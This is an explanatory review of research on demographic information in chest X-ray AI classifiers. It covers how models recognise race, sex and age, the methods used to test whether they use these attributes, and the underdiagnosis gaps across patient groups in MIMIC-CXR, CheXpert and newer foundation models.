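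Degrading the images did little to stop the models recognising race. When the team clipped the brightest pixels of MIMIC-CXR images to hide differences in bone density, the AUROC for identifying Black patients was 0.96. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, and results were better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. With the coarse structure filtered out, models still recognised race in images that the radiologists on the team could not identify as X-rays. Covering any one square of a three-by-three grid made little difference, and models shown only one square usually did almost as well as with the whole image. They did worse with only the lungs, or with everything except the lungs, than with the full image.

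The signal is therefore spread over the whole image, and no single cue is necessary. Bone, build and disease may still contribute, because a network that loses one cue can use others, and many weak cues can add up. The team accepts that a combination of features may be part of the explanation. A network trained on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits badly with the team's other results. The smaller training set may be responsible, since balancing data usually means discarding images, but the result leaves some doubt about how small a role disease plays.

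### How much of the signal comes from the way staff take the images

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that, in a set of about 141,000 X-rays, 75.9% of the images of White patients were AP, against 68.9% for Black patients. This casts doubt on the argument by Gichoya and colleagues that MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert patients went through the same imaging process, "presumably independently of race". The difference is small, however, and ranking Black and White patients by projection alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.53.

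The same work used generated images to exaggerate or weaken visual attributes that affected the predicted race, and a panel described what changed. As the predicted probability of "Black" rose, the bones stood out more and the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs. Bone density could explain the more prominent bones, while the lower collarbones may have more to do with posture and the angle of the X-ray beam.

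In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) trained models on only the percentage of pixels in each image with each shade of grey from 1 to 255, without their positions. On 298,827 images from MIMIC-CXR and three academic health centres, a set of decision trees separated Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.77.

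Part of this figure probably comes from the hospital shortcut. The same kind of model reached an AUROC of only 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.66 on the other hospitals combined, so pooling the data gave a better result than either part. Black patients account for about 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 40% of the rest. Predicting race only from whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.63. A model can infer the hospital from grey levels because equipment and file conversion differ. Within MIMIC-CXR alone, pixel counts do predict race, but only weakly.

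Burns and colleagues also trained networks on full images from a single scanner model at Emory. The networks predicted race with an AUROC of 0.99, whether or not the team held the tube voltage and exposure constant. Those settings therefore can't account for most of the signal, at least at Emory, though positioning and image processing might still contribute.

How staff acquire the images can also affect diagnosis. *RadDiff* (2026) summarises work by Lotter which found that acquisition factors make patients of some races look less abnormal, so a classifier can overlook their disease. *RadDiff* presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. Its developers trained a network on 15,000 X-rays, a third each from Asian, Black and White patients, and compared images that the network confidently classed as White or Asian. They conclude that race recognition rests largely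 on non-biological cues. The comparison is too weak to support this conclusion, because it only finds features that accompany a prediction, and the network may be responding to something else.

### Sex, age and insurance

A model's ability to read sex and age is easier to explain than its ability to read race, because sex and age visibly affect the body. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour and colleagues report nearly perfect AUROCs for sex on all three datasets and at least 0.90 for age on two of them. When their network predicted sex, it focused on breast tissue and the shoulder blades.

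They also predicted the patient's type of health insurance, with an AUROC of 0.70. The network focused on the edges of bones and on joints, which suggests that it was estimating age. Age helps predict insurance type because most Americans become eligible for Medicare at 65. A classifier that uses age could therefore make different errors on different insurance groups, even if it has learned nothing else about insurance.

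For race, Jabbour and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.66, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.79. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the training method explains the low score. Jabbour's network first learned from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and the team then adapted only its final layers to 1,296 X-rays from their own institution. A network with all its layers trained to recognise race can predict it much more accurately. This difference matters for diagnosis because disease classifiers aren't trained to recognise race.

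### Why encoding is not the same as use

Researchers usually test whether a disease classifier has learned features that predict race or sex by freezing its backbone and replacing the final layer with one trained to predict them. Glocker and colleagues call this the supervised prediction layer information test, or SPLIT. Gichoya and colleagues had already used it on disease classifiers and concluded that the classifiers were at risk of relying on race.

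Glocker and colleagues use points that each have a colour and a shape to explain why this doesn't follow. A model learns to predict a point's colour from two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the question is whether it uses the point's shape to do so.

| Scenario | How the features relate to colour and shape | Can a new layer predict shape? | Does the colour model use shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Colour depends only on *x*₁ and shape only on *x*₂ | No | No |
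| B | Both depend on both features, but with different weights | Yes | No |
| C | Colour and shape largely coincide | Yes | It may, and the two are hard to separate |

Suppose in scenario B a point is blue if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is positive, and a cross if *x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive. The colour model uses both features, so a new layer can subtract one from the other and identify every shape correctly. But the colour model's score is the sum. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, the difference can't be predicted from the sum, and the shape has no influence on the predicted colour.

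A positive SPLIT result is therefore necessary but not sufficient evidence that the classifier uses race. The final layer receives only the features, so it could not use race if they contained no information about it. If they do, the classifier could be in scenario B or C, and even a perfect score would not distinguish between them.

To see how much a positive result means in practice, Glocker and colleagues ran SPLIT on four DenseNet-121 backbones, two of which had never learned to detect disease. The AUROCs for race on CheXpert were:

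| What the backbone had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, but its features predicted race as accurately as those of the disease classifiers. Features from a network with random weights also kept much of the signal. For sex, the AUROC was above 0.90 with the ImageNet backbone and with both disease backbones, and the results on MIMIC-CXR were similar. The fact that race can be predicted from a disease classifier's features is therefore poor evidence that the classifier learned anything about race from being trained to diagnose.

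### Training on disease, race and sex together

Glocker and colleagues then trained one DenseNet-121 to predict disease, race and sex at the same time. The disease predictions did not improve, although making race and sex easily available should have helped if they were useful for diagnosis. The AUROC for pleural effusion stayed at 0.90 on MIMIC-CXR and fell from 0.87 to 0.86 on CheXpert.

SPLIT found less information about race and sex in the ordinary classifier than in the joint one, with an average AUROC about 0.17 lower for race and 0.07 lower for sex. If the ordinary classifier had already been using race and sex as much as was helpful, the two should have scored about the same. This makes heavy use of race unlikely, but a classifier could use a weak signal without encoding race as strongly as a network trained to recognise it.

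The team also looked for the directions in which the 1,024 features varied most across CheXpert images. In the ordinary classifier, the main direction separated healthy from ill patients. Young patients clustered with the healthy ones, while race and sex formed no visible pattern. In the joint network, sex dominated the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. This analysis makes the directions perpendicular, so the result resembles scenario B.

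Plots like these can miss small effects, and statistical tests did find some. Even after Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images to even out age and disease prevalence between racial groups, the effusion scores of Black patients were distributed differently from those of White and Asian patients. They found no strong evidence that the classifiers used race, but they don't rule it out.

Their error rates on MIMIC-CXR give a further reason for caution. Effusion is less common in images of Black patients (16%) than in those of White patients (27%). At a shared threshold, the results for effusion were:

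| | Ordinary classifier | Joint network |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, White patients | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| True positive rate, Black patients | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| False positive rate, White patients | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| False positive rate, Black patients | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, White patients | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| AUROC, Black patients | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The gap in true positive rate grew from 5 to 12 percentage points, although neither AUROC changed. This would happen if the joint network lowered the scores of all Black patients to reflect their lower prevalence, because a uniform shift doesn't affect the AUROC within a group. The confidence intervals account only for the choice of test images, so some of the change may be due to chance in training. Still, the table shows why a steady AUROC is weak evidence that a classifier ignores race.

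### Changing how strongly a classifier encodes age

To find out whether encoding affects the diagnosis, one can change the encoding and see what happens to the errors. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues developed such a method, called shortcut testing or ShorT, in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. For age, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier for one finding, then freeze its backbone and train a new layer to predict age. The average error in years measures how strongly the classifier encodes age.
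2. Add an age-predicting layer to the original classifier and retrain the whole network. A multiplier controls how this layer influences the backbone: a positive value pushes information about age into the features, and a negative value pushes it out.
3. Repeat this with 25 multipliers and five random starting points each. For every one of the 125 classifiers, measure the AUROC, the encoding of age and the unfairness across ages.
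4. Set aside classifiers with an AUROC below 0.8 and check whether unfairness rises with the encoding of age among the rest. If it does, the method counts this as a shortcut.

The measure of unfairness treats age as continuous. The team fits one logistic curve for how the chance of a positive call changes with age among patients who have the finding, and another among patients who don't. The measure, *s*, is the average steepness of the two curves, ignoring whether they rise or fall. Over ten years, the odds of a positive call change by a factor of about e^(10*s*), so an *s* of 0.01 means a change of roughly 10% per decade and 0.02 means 22%.

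Brown and colleagues applied the test to effusion on ChestX-ray14. An ordinary classifier's features predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone would give an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4, so the classifier encoded age only weakly. The team also made two training sets. They biased one by dropping many older patients without effusion and many younger patients with it, and balanced the other so that patients with and without effusion had similar ages.

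| Training set | How much older patients with effusion were | AUROC | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About the same age | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

Classifiers with a smaller age error, and hence a stronger encoding of age, were less fair. This negative correlation between age error and unfairness was strong in the biased set, weak in the original and absent in the balanced one. Reducing the age information in the features roughly halved the unfairness on the biased data but slightly lowered AUROC.

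The clearest evidence that encoding age differs from using it comes from classifiers that encoded age about equally well. Among those with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average *s* was 0.0016 after training on balanced data and 0.0384 after training on biased data, which correspond to differences of 1.6% and 47% per decade. Using age had helped the classifier during training only when the data were biased.

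For race, the team tested classifiers that detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays. Classifiers that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.47), and some of the fairer ones were as accurate as the original. This doesn't contradict Glocker and colleagues, who looked at effusion and "no finding", because a classifier can use race for one disease and not for another.

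ShorT detects a shortcut but does not measure its size. In a separate experiment on skin photographs, Brown and colleagues found a correlation of −0.18 for acne, which was not significant, and concluded that a shortcut probably did not cause the unfairness. On the original X-ray data, they found a significant correlation of −0.22 and concluded that there was a shortcut. The two correlations are too close to support opposite conclusions. Removing age information from the features may also remove signs of disease that are common in old people, which would change the errors whether or not the model used a shortcut. The team ran none of these experiments on MIMIC-CXR.

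*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead compares demographic encoding with fairness gaps across many classifiers, but classifiers that differ in encoding may also differ in other ways.

### Removing an attribute from the features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements on MIMIC-CXR in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They ran 230,697 images through six foundation models (large networks trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks), none of which had been trained on MIMIC-CXR. They kept the networks' weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on their features for each of ten findings.

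To test whether a classifier used an attribute, researchers fitted a linear formula that predicted the features from that attribute. They subtracted the predictions from the features, retrained the classifier on what remained and measured how much its AUROC fell.

| Attribute | AUROC for recognising it from the features | Average fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
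| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Removing age lowered performance by 0.012. The size of the drop depended mainly on how strongly the attribute was associated with the finding in the data, which explained 51% of the variation across 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model. How strongly the model encoded the attribute explained less than an additional 1%. Age matters more than sex because it is both visible in the image and linked to many of the findings. The result for sex agrees with an earlier experiment by Janizek and colleagues on CheXpert, where a network couldn't predict sex from the pneumonia score.

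Here too, a whole group's scores can shift without changing the AUROC within that group. Removing a yes-or-no attribute subtracts the same amount from the features of everyone in a group, so this AUROC couldn't change if the classifier's weights stayed the same.

Kim and colleagues found that removing race barely changed the gap in AUROC between racial groups (0.071 before, 0.070 after). They take this as evidence that the gap doesn't come from a linear use of race. This is right for AUROC, but the method almost guarantees it, since only retraining the weights could have changed the gap. The comparison would not detect a use of race that pushes more Black patients below a shared threshold. The underdiagnosis rate depends on a threshold, so the result is weak evidence about how race affects missed disease.

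The removal was also incomplete, as a nonlinear network could still recognise sex and race from what remained, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. When the team used a nonlinear removal method on five of the attributes, heart failure and age again mattered most and sex and race least. All these results apply to frozen networks. Developers often fine-tune the whole network for diagnosis, which could change what information it uses.

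### Changing race in the image

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, change the image instead of the features. They train an image generator to separate race from everything else in an X-ray, and use it to create versions of the same X-ray with a different race. They then run the classifier on each version and test statistically whether its predictions depend on race.

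The team tested 100 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and 100 on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, the method flagged 95.7% of the strongly biased classifiers and 14.7% of the least biased. These rates are limited evidence of the method's accuracy, because the researchers had no independent way to know which classifiers were biased. They judged bias by how often a classifier's answers changed across the generated images, so the method and the standard for judging it relied on the same image generator. On synthetic data, where the researchers knew which models were biased, the method flagged 96.1% of the biased models and 22.0% of those with little or no bias.

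The approach depends on changing race and nothing else. A separate network recognised the intended race in 89% to 94% of the generated MIMIC-CXR images, which confirms that race changed but not that signs of disease stayed the same. On both datasets, all the effusion classifiers were in the more biased part of the range, which fits the shift in Black patients' effusion scores that Glocker and colleagues found. But Black patients have fewer effusions in the same data that the generator was trained on, so it might also draw less fluid when it changes an image from White to Black, in which case a lower effusion score would be correct.

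### When is it legitimate to use age or sex?

A classifier should use age if its score is meant to estimate risk, but the doctor reading the score needs to know that it does, or the doctor may count age twice. Suppose the image alone suggests even odds of disease, and the patient's young age cuts those odds to a third. A classifier that takes age into account returns a score of 0.25, which is odds of 1 to 3. If the doctor then makes the same adjustment for age again, the odds fall to 1 to 9, and the doctor estimates the risk at 10% instead of 25%.

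Sex can help a classifier interpret an image, much as projection does. Breast tissue absorbs X-rays and can make the lower part of the lungs look hazy, so a classifier that recognises breast tissue can avoid mistaking the haze for disease. A classifier can also use sex in a different way, by raising or lowering its score for a disease that is more common in one sex. Removing all information about sex would prevent both uses.

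SPLIT doesn't establish whether a model uses an attribute, so it can't show whether the use is legitimate. Kim and colleagues' removal test measures whether an attribute is useful on data from the same hospital. Shortcuts are useful there too, so the test can't distinguish them from legitimate use. Ma and colleagues' generated images suit attributes that should not affect the diagnosis. If researchers applied the same method to age, a changed diagnosis could reflect a shortcut or a sensible adjustment for risk.

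ShorT comes closest to addressing the question. Brown and colleagues count the influence of an attribute as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. They treat race as a social construct and consider almost any use of it suspect. Their definition could miss a strong shortcut, because a shortcut can also improve measured performance. When they artificially strengthened the link between age and effusion in the training set, the AUROC on data with the same bias rose from 0.882 to 0.901. A better check would be to test the classifier on data where age and disease are related differently, and to look separately at young patients with an effusion and old patients without one.

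## Which patients do the models serve worse, and by how much?

On MIMIC-CXR, classifiers wrongly label young patients as healthy more often than old ones, women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic patients more often than White ones. The gap is usually largest between age groups. But classifiers also raise more false alarms about old patients and are worse at telling which of them are ill, so old patients aren't better served overall.

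### Who gets wrongly cleared

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained the same kind of network separately on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a combination of all three. The combined dataset had 707,626 images and the eight labels that the three datasets share. Their main outcome was the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom the classifier labels healthy. They also measured the overdiagnosis rate, the share of patients without an abnormality whom it fails to label healthy.

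On MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The groups with the highest rates in each dataset were:

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Women | Men | Women |
| Age | 0–20 | 20–40 | Over 80 | 0–20 |
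| Age, among women only | 0–20 | 20–40 | 0–20 | 0–20 |

*Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the study by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, describes the difference between women and men on CheXpert as slight.

ChestX-ray14 is the exception, with men and patients over 80 faring worst. The estimate for patients over 80 rests on only 37 test images, so it may be due to chance. The dataset also differs from the others in ways that could matter: it comes from a research hospital that admits patients for illnesses it is studying, it has no side-view images, and its "no finding" label means the absence of a different list of diseases.

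The classifier often did even worse on patients who belonged to two of the affected groups. On MIMIC-CXR, it wrongly cleared Hispanic women more often than White women, and it made this error most often for patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest error rates, so a shortage of training images can't fully explain the differences.

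The 2021 study plots these rates as charts. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of 12.2 percentage points between the highest and lowest underdiagnosis rates on MIMIC-CXR among four groups defined by combinations of race and sex. For every 100 images showing an abnormality in each group, the classifier wrongly cleared about 12 more in the worst-served group than in the best-served one.

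The gap in the 2021 study is very unlikely to be an accident of which patients ended up in the test set. The study's confidence intervals can't be used to show this, because they come from five training runs tested on the same patients and so reflect only chance variation in training. Many patients also have several images, and a classifier that gets one of them wrong will often get the others wrong too. Lotfinia and colleagues measured the effect of this by shuffling race labels among patients, so that any gap had to be accidental. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time, when it should have done so 5% of the time. After adjusting for repeated images, they estimate that chance alone would produce a gap of 3.6 points between the four groups in the 2021 study, which is less than a third of the observed gap.

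The wrongly cleared patients were also more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have an effusion, presumably because a small lesion is easier to overlook than a pool of fluid.

### Noise or a tilt towards "no finding"

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that, on MIMIC-CXR, patient groups with high underdiagnosis rates (ill patients wrongly cleared) had low overdiagnosis rates (false alarms about healthy patients). The same was true of the combined groups. If the classifier simply read women's images less reliably, for example, it should both miss more disease in women and raise more false alarms about healthy women. The researchers conclude that the classifier is biased towards predicting "no finding" for the underdiagnosed groups.

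This is a good argument against noise as the only explanation, but it doesn't show what causes the pattern. Any classifier that gives one group lower disease scores than another will produce it at a shared threshold. The scores could be lower because the classifier has learned a shortcut, or because disease is rarer or milder in that group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that the classifier amplifies doctors' tendency to underdiagnose some groups, but other researchers have disputed this interpretation in print.

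A tilt can also hide poorer discrimination between sick and healthy patients. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, checked for this by comparing AUROCs, which a uniform shift in a group's scores can't affect. For Black and White patients on MIMIC-CXR, they found the same tilt as the 2021 study but no significant difference in AUROC or calibration error. For older patients, they found both problems. Every method they tried had a much lower AUROC for "no finding" in this group, so poorer discrimination partly explains their higher overdiagnosis rate. One plausible reason is that old lungs often show harmless changes that resemble disease.

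### Why a clean result means less for an old patient

The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom the classifier labels healthy. The false discovery rate here is the share of patients labeled healthy who are actually ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that this second rate was lower for women than for men, and lower for young patients than for old ones.

The reversal comes from differences in prevalence. Zhang and colleagues report that 63% of MIMIC-CXR images of patients aged 18 to 40 are labeled "no finding", compared with 23% of images of patients over 80. The example below applies these percentages to 1,000 patients in each age group, using invented error rates.

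| | Aged 18–40 | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with no finding | 630 | 230 |
| Of these, correctly cleared | 504 (80%) | 115 (50%) |
| Patients with an abnormality | 370 | 770 |
| Of these, wrongly cleared | 111 (30%) | 77 (10%) |
| Share of all cleared patients who are ill | 111/615 = 18% | 77/192 = 40% |

The models are three times as likely to give a clean result to an ill young patient as to an ill old one. But a clean result is more likely to be wrong if the patient is old, because so few old patients are free of abnormalities.

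Both numbers are reasonable to look at, but no adjustment can remove all the gaps at once. When prevalence differs between two groups, only a perfect classifier can have the same underdiagnosis rate, overdiagnosis rate and false discovery rate in both. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues prioritize the underdiagnosis rate because a classifier used for triage would send patients it wrongly labeled healthy to the back of the queue.

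### Race, sex and insurance in newer classifiers

A replication also found the racial gap in "no finding" errors. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, trained a DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR with one image per patient, which avoids the problem of repeated images. They tested it on 1,757 images, chosen so that five racial groups had roughly equal numbers of cases of each label. The underdiagnosis rate differed significantly between racial groups, but the AUROC did not. The ROC curves for Black and White patients nearly coincided, but the shared threshold put the two groups at different points on them.

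Lotfinia and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale. They froze nine public image networks and trained a simple classifier on each network's features for each of 13 findings, for a total of 117 classifiers. Each classifier used one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of cases in the validation data. The classifiers predict specific findings such as pneumothorax, so a false positive here is a false alarm and not a wrongly cleared patient.

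Within MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 of the 117 classifiers. In the typical classifier, the highest and lowest rates among racial groups were 12 percentage points apart. On CheXpert, the difference was significant in 54 classifiers, and the typical gap was 6 points. No classifier had a significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital, but the test on MIMIC-CXR would usually have missed a difference smaller than about 0.08.

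Fewer false alarms often came with more missed disease. On MIMIC-CXR, Hispanic patients had the lowest false positive rate in 89 classifiers and the lowest true positive rate in 61. On CheXpert, which has no Hispanic group, Black patients had the lowest false positive rate in 68 classifiers and the lowest true positive rate in 69. The link between the two was weaker there, as the same group was lowest on both measures in only 48 of the 117 classifiers, compared with 39 expected by chance. The contrast was sharp among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40:

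| Patients under 40 | Findings detected, per 100 present | False alarms, per 100 absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 50 | 13 |
| White | 70 | 28 |

These figures are medians across the 117 classifiers, and the test set had only 552 Hispanic patients of all ages. No racial difference in true positive rate reached significance when the team analysed each hospital as a whole. The 20-point difference in detection is therefore worth following up but isn't yet a reliable estimate.

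The results for sex were similar. On MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rate differed significantly between women and men in 93 classifiers, but the AUROC did not differ significantly in any. In 102 classifiers, the sex with fewer false positives also had more missed findings.

Insurance gaps are harder to interpret because insurance depends so much on age. In the data from the two hospitals, patients aged 60 or over account for 81% of the images of Medicare patients, 28% of those of Medicaid patients and 32% of those of privately insured patients. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age at the same hospital, most of the insurance differences were no longer significant. The 2021 study left Medicare out of its comparison because of this link with age, and still found higher underdiagnosis of Medicaid patients. Judging roughly by the shares above, Medicaid and privately insured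 patients are close in age, so age doesn't fully explain that result and something else may contribute.

### A model trained on reports, compared with radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues tested whether the gaps persist when a model learns without disease labels (*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, 2025). They mainly studied CheXzero, which is OpenAI's general-purpose CLIP model further trained on MIMIC-CXR images paired with their reports.

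On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero had higher underdiagnosis rates for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, much like the 2021 classifier. The gap between younger and older women was especially wide. CheXzero wrongly labelled ill women aged 18 to 40 as healthy about 20 percentage points more often than ill women over 80. Black women also had a particularly high underdiagnosis rate. Overdiagnosis again showed the opposite pattern, with more false alarms for the older women.

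The comparison with radiologists used 666 CheXpert images that three board-certified radiologists had read independently. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.92 for an enlarged mediastinum (the central part of the chest, including the heart), 0.94 for effusion and 0.92 for lung opacity. But its rate of missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did, most of all between White men and Black women.

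This comparison warrants some caution. Yang and colleagues averaged the three radiologists' results, so if one missed more disease in women and another missed more in men, their biases would partly cancel out. The reference diagnoses also came from radiologists, so the comparison would not reveal a bias that all radiologists share. The reported p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, are too small for 666 images. They probably come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as independent evidence. The direction of the result may well be right, but the result is much less certain than those p-values imply.

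The gaps were often larger for rarer findings. Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings in PadChest that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. For 31 of them, the rate of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men. For 45, it differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The most extreme values are unreliable because they come from so few images. The largest sex gap, 24 points for multiple nodules, is based on 102 images, and an age gap of 100 points for tracheostomy tubes is based on 163.

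Three other radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, tried to guess the sex, age and race of patients from 480 MIMIC-CXR images. They did fairly well on sex, worse on age and barely better than chance on race. A simple classifier trained on CheXzero's features recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78 and patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUROC of 0.94. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information may drive the gaps, but they did not test whether CheXzero uses it when making diagnoses.

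### Have the gaps narrowed?

Newer models are often more accurate, but there is little evidence that they perform more equally across patient groups. Gaps are hard to compare directly across studies because researchers choose different groups, thresholds and outcomes. Studies that test older and newer designs in the same way are more informative.

Ben Glocker's team found that a foundation model was less accurate on CheXpert than their own DenseNet-121 and had larger disparities between patient groups, according to RSNA's press release *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023). The foundation model was trained on more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the US, and AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias* identifies it as Google's SupCon. The team measured performance with Youden's J, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive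 rate, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across the three versions of the foundation model they tested, J for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the model's average across groups, and J for effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These losses are relative, so if the average J were 0.60, an 11% loss would reduce it to about 0.53.

Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a DenseNet trained on labels. The two were almost equally accurate on "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.84. CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups on MIMIC-CXR, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on CheXpert, ChestX-ray14, PadChest and the Vietnamese dataset VinDr.

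High accuracy doesn't prevent large age gaps. Chavoshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, trained classifiers on the features of RAD-DINO, CheXagent and a Google model to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97 on frontal images. Across all the methods they tried, the widest gaps were between age groups, up to 28 points in underdiagnosis and 30 in overdiagnosis. The analysis covered 1.3 million X-rays, but the published abstract doesn't name their source, so these figures can't be compared with those for MIMIC-CXR. On MIMIC-CXR, Sourget and colleagues also found that age mattered more than sex or race in six models trained on images with reports, but they did not compare error rates at a threshold.

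The most recent audit, by Lotfinia and colleagues, tested nine networks, including medical ones and general ones such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which learned mostly from everyday images. In every network, false positive rates differed significantly by race for at least 12 of the 13 findings. The audit didn't cover chatbots that accept X-rays, which may behave differently.

The team also trained 22 networks of its own on MIMIC-CXR to see what would change the gap. Training on reports helped a little. In 51 of the 54 comparisons where the gap differed significantly, it was smaller for the network trained on reports than for the one trained another way, though it rarely disappeared. Training on equal numbers of images from each racial group didn't help. The typical gap within a hospital was 9.6 points with balanced data, compared with 8.9 points with the original mix, 9.2 points for the public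 networks, and 9.3 points for an untrained network with random weights.

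## Do the gaps come from the model, the data or the test?

A classifier built on a network with random weights shows about the same racial gap as one built on a trained network, which suggests that at least part of the gap comes from the patients or their labels. Researchers had already argued about the source of such gaps in 2022, after Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that classifiers wrongly label young, female, Black and Hispanic patients as healthy more often than other patients. *Nature Medicine* published two critiques of the study and the team's reply to both.

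### The objection

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, don't dispute the measured gaps, and they don't maintain that the classifiers are fair. They object that the experiment can't separate a biased classifier from biased data. In their account, patient groups in these datasets can differ in at least three ways:

- Population shift: the groups have a different make-up, for example because one is younger.
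- Prevalence shift: some diseases are more common in one group than in another.
- Annotation shift: the same appearance gets different labels in different groups, for example because doctors overlook more disease in one of them.

Population and prevalence shift do not change which label is correct for a given image. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that these shifts still raise or lower a group's true and false positive rates together when all groups share one threshold, which is the pattern in the 2021 study. On CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, but to 15% of White, 14% of Asian and 21% of Black women under 40. Developers could correct the resulting gaps by resampling the data, reweighting the training images or adjusting the thresholds. Annotation shift is harder to fix. If a hazy patch counts as disease in one group and as healthy in another,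 no single rule fits both groups' labels, and relabeling the images may be the only remedy.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each dataset at random, so any label bias in the training images is also in the test images. Scoring against those biased test labels will make a classifier that has learned the bias look fair and one that has avoided it look unfair. If the test labels were correct, the training labels would be correct too, because they come from the same pool, and the classifier would have had no label bias to learn.

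Correct labels don't guarantee a fair model. They remove bias in the labels, but a classifier can still learn a shortcut from them, as it does with chest drains.

*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) raised the related problem of confounding. Age is an obvious candidate because it differs between racial groups and also affects how often a classifier errs. Calculations and later experiments can test much of both objections.

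### What overlooked disease does to the test

Take two groups of 1,000 patients with 400 ill people in each (the numbers are invented). Doctors recognise every ill patient in group A but overlook 100 of the 400 in group B, whose labels therefore show 300 ill and 700 healthy. One classifier recognises every ill patient. Another has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes exactly. Neither makes an error in group A. In group B, the results are:

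| | Accurate classifier | Classifier that repeats the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| True underdiagnosis rate | 0% | 25% (100/400) |
| Underdiagnosis rate according to the labels | 0% | 0% |
| Overdiagnosis rate according to the labels | 14% (100/700) | 0% |

Bernhardt and colleagues are right that the test ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order. But the accurate classifier appears to raise too many false alarms in the group whose disease doctors overlook. The 2021 study found the opposite in the groups it describes as underserved, with more wrongly cleared patients and fewer false alarms. Overlooked disease in the test labels can't produce that pattern in a fair classifier, and more likely hid part of a real gap.

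Label errors in the other direction, where healthy patients are marked as having a disease, could also produce the observed pattern. If these errors were more common in one group, perhaps because the labelling program misread negations, a classifier that correctly classified those patients as healthy would seem to underdiagnose that group.

Label bias in the training data could also produce this pattern. If doctors missed a random quarter of the disease cases in group B, an ambiguous image that would get a disease score of 0.60 in group A would get 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 in group B. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would label only the group B patient as healthy.

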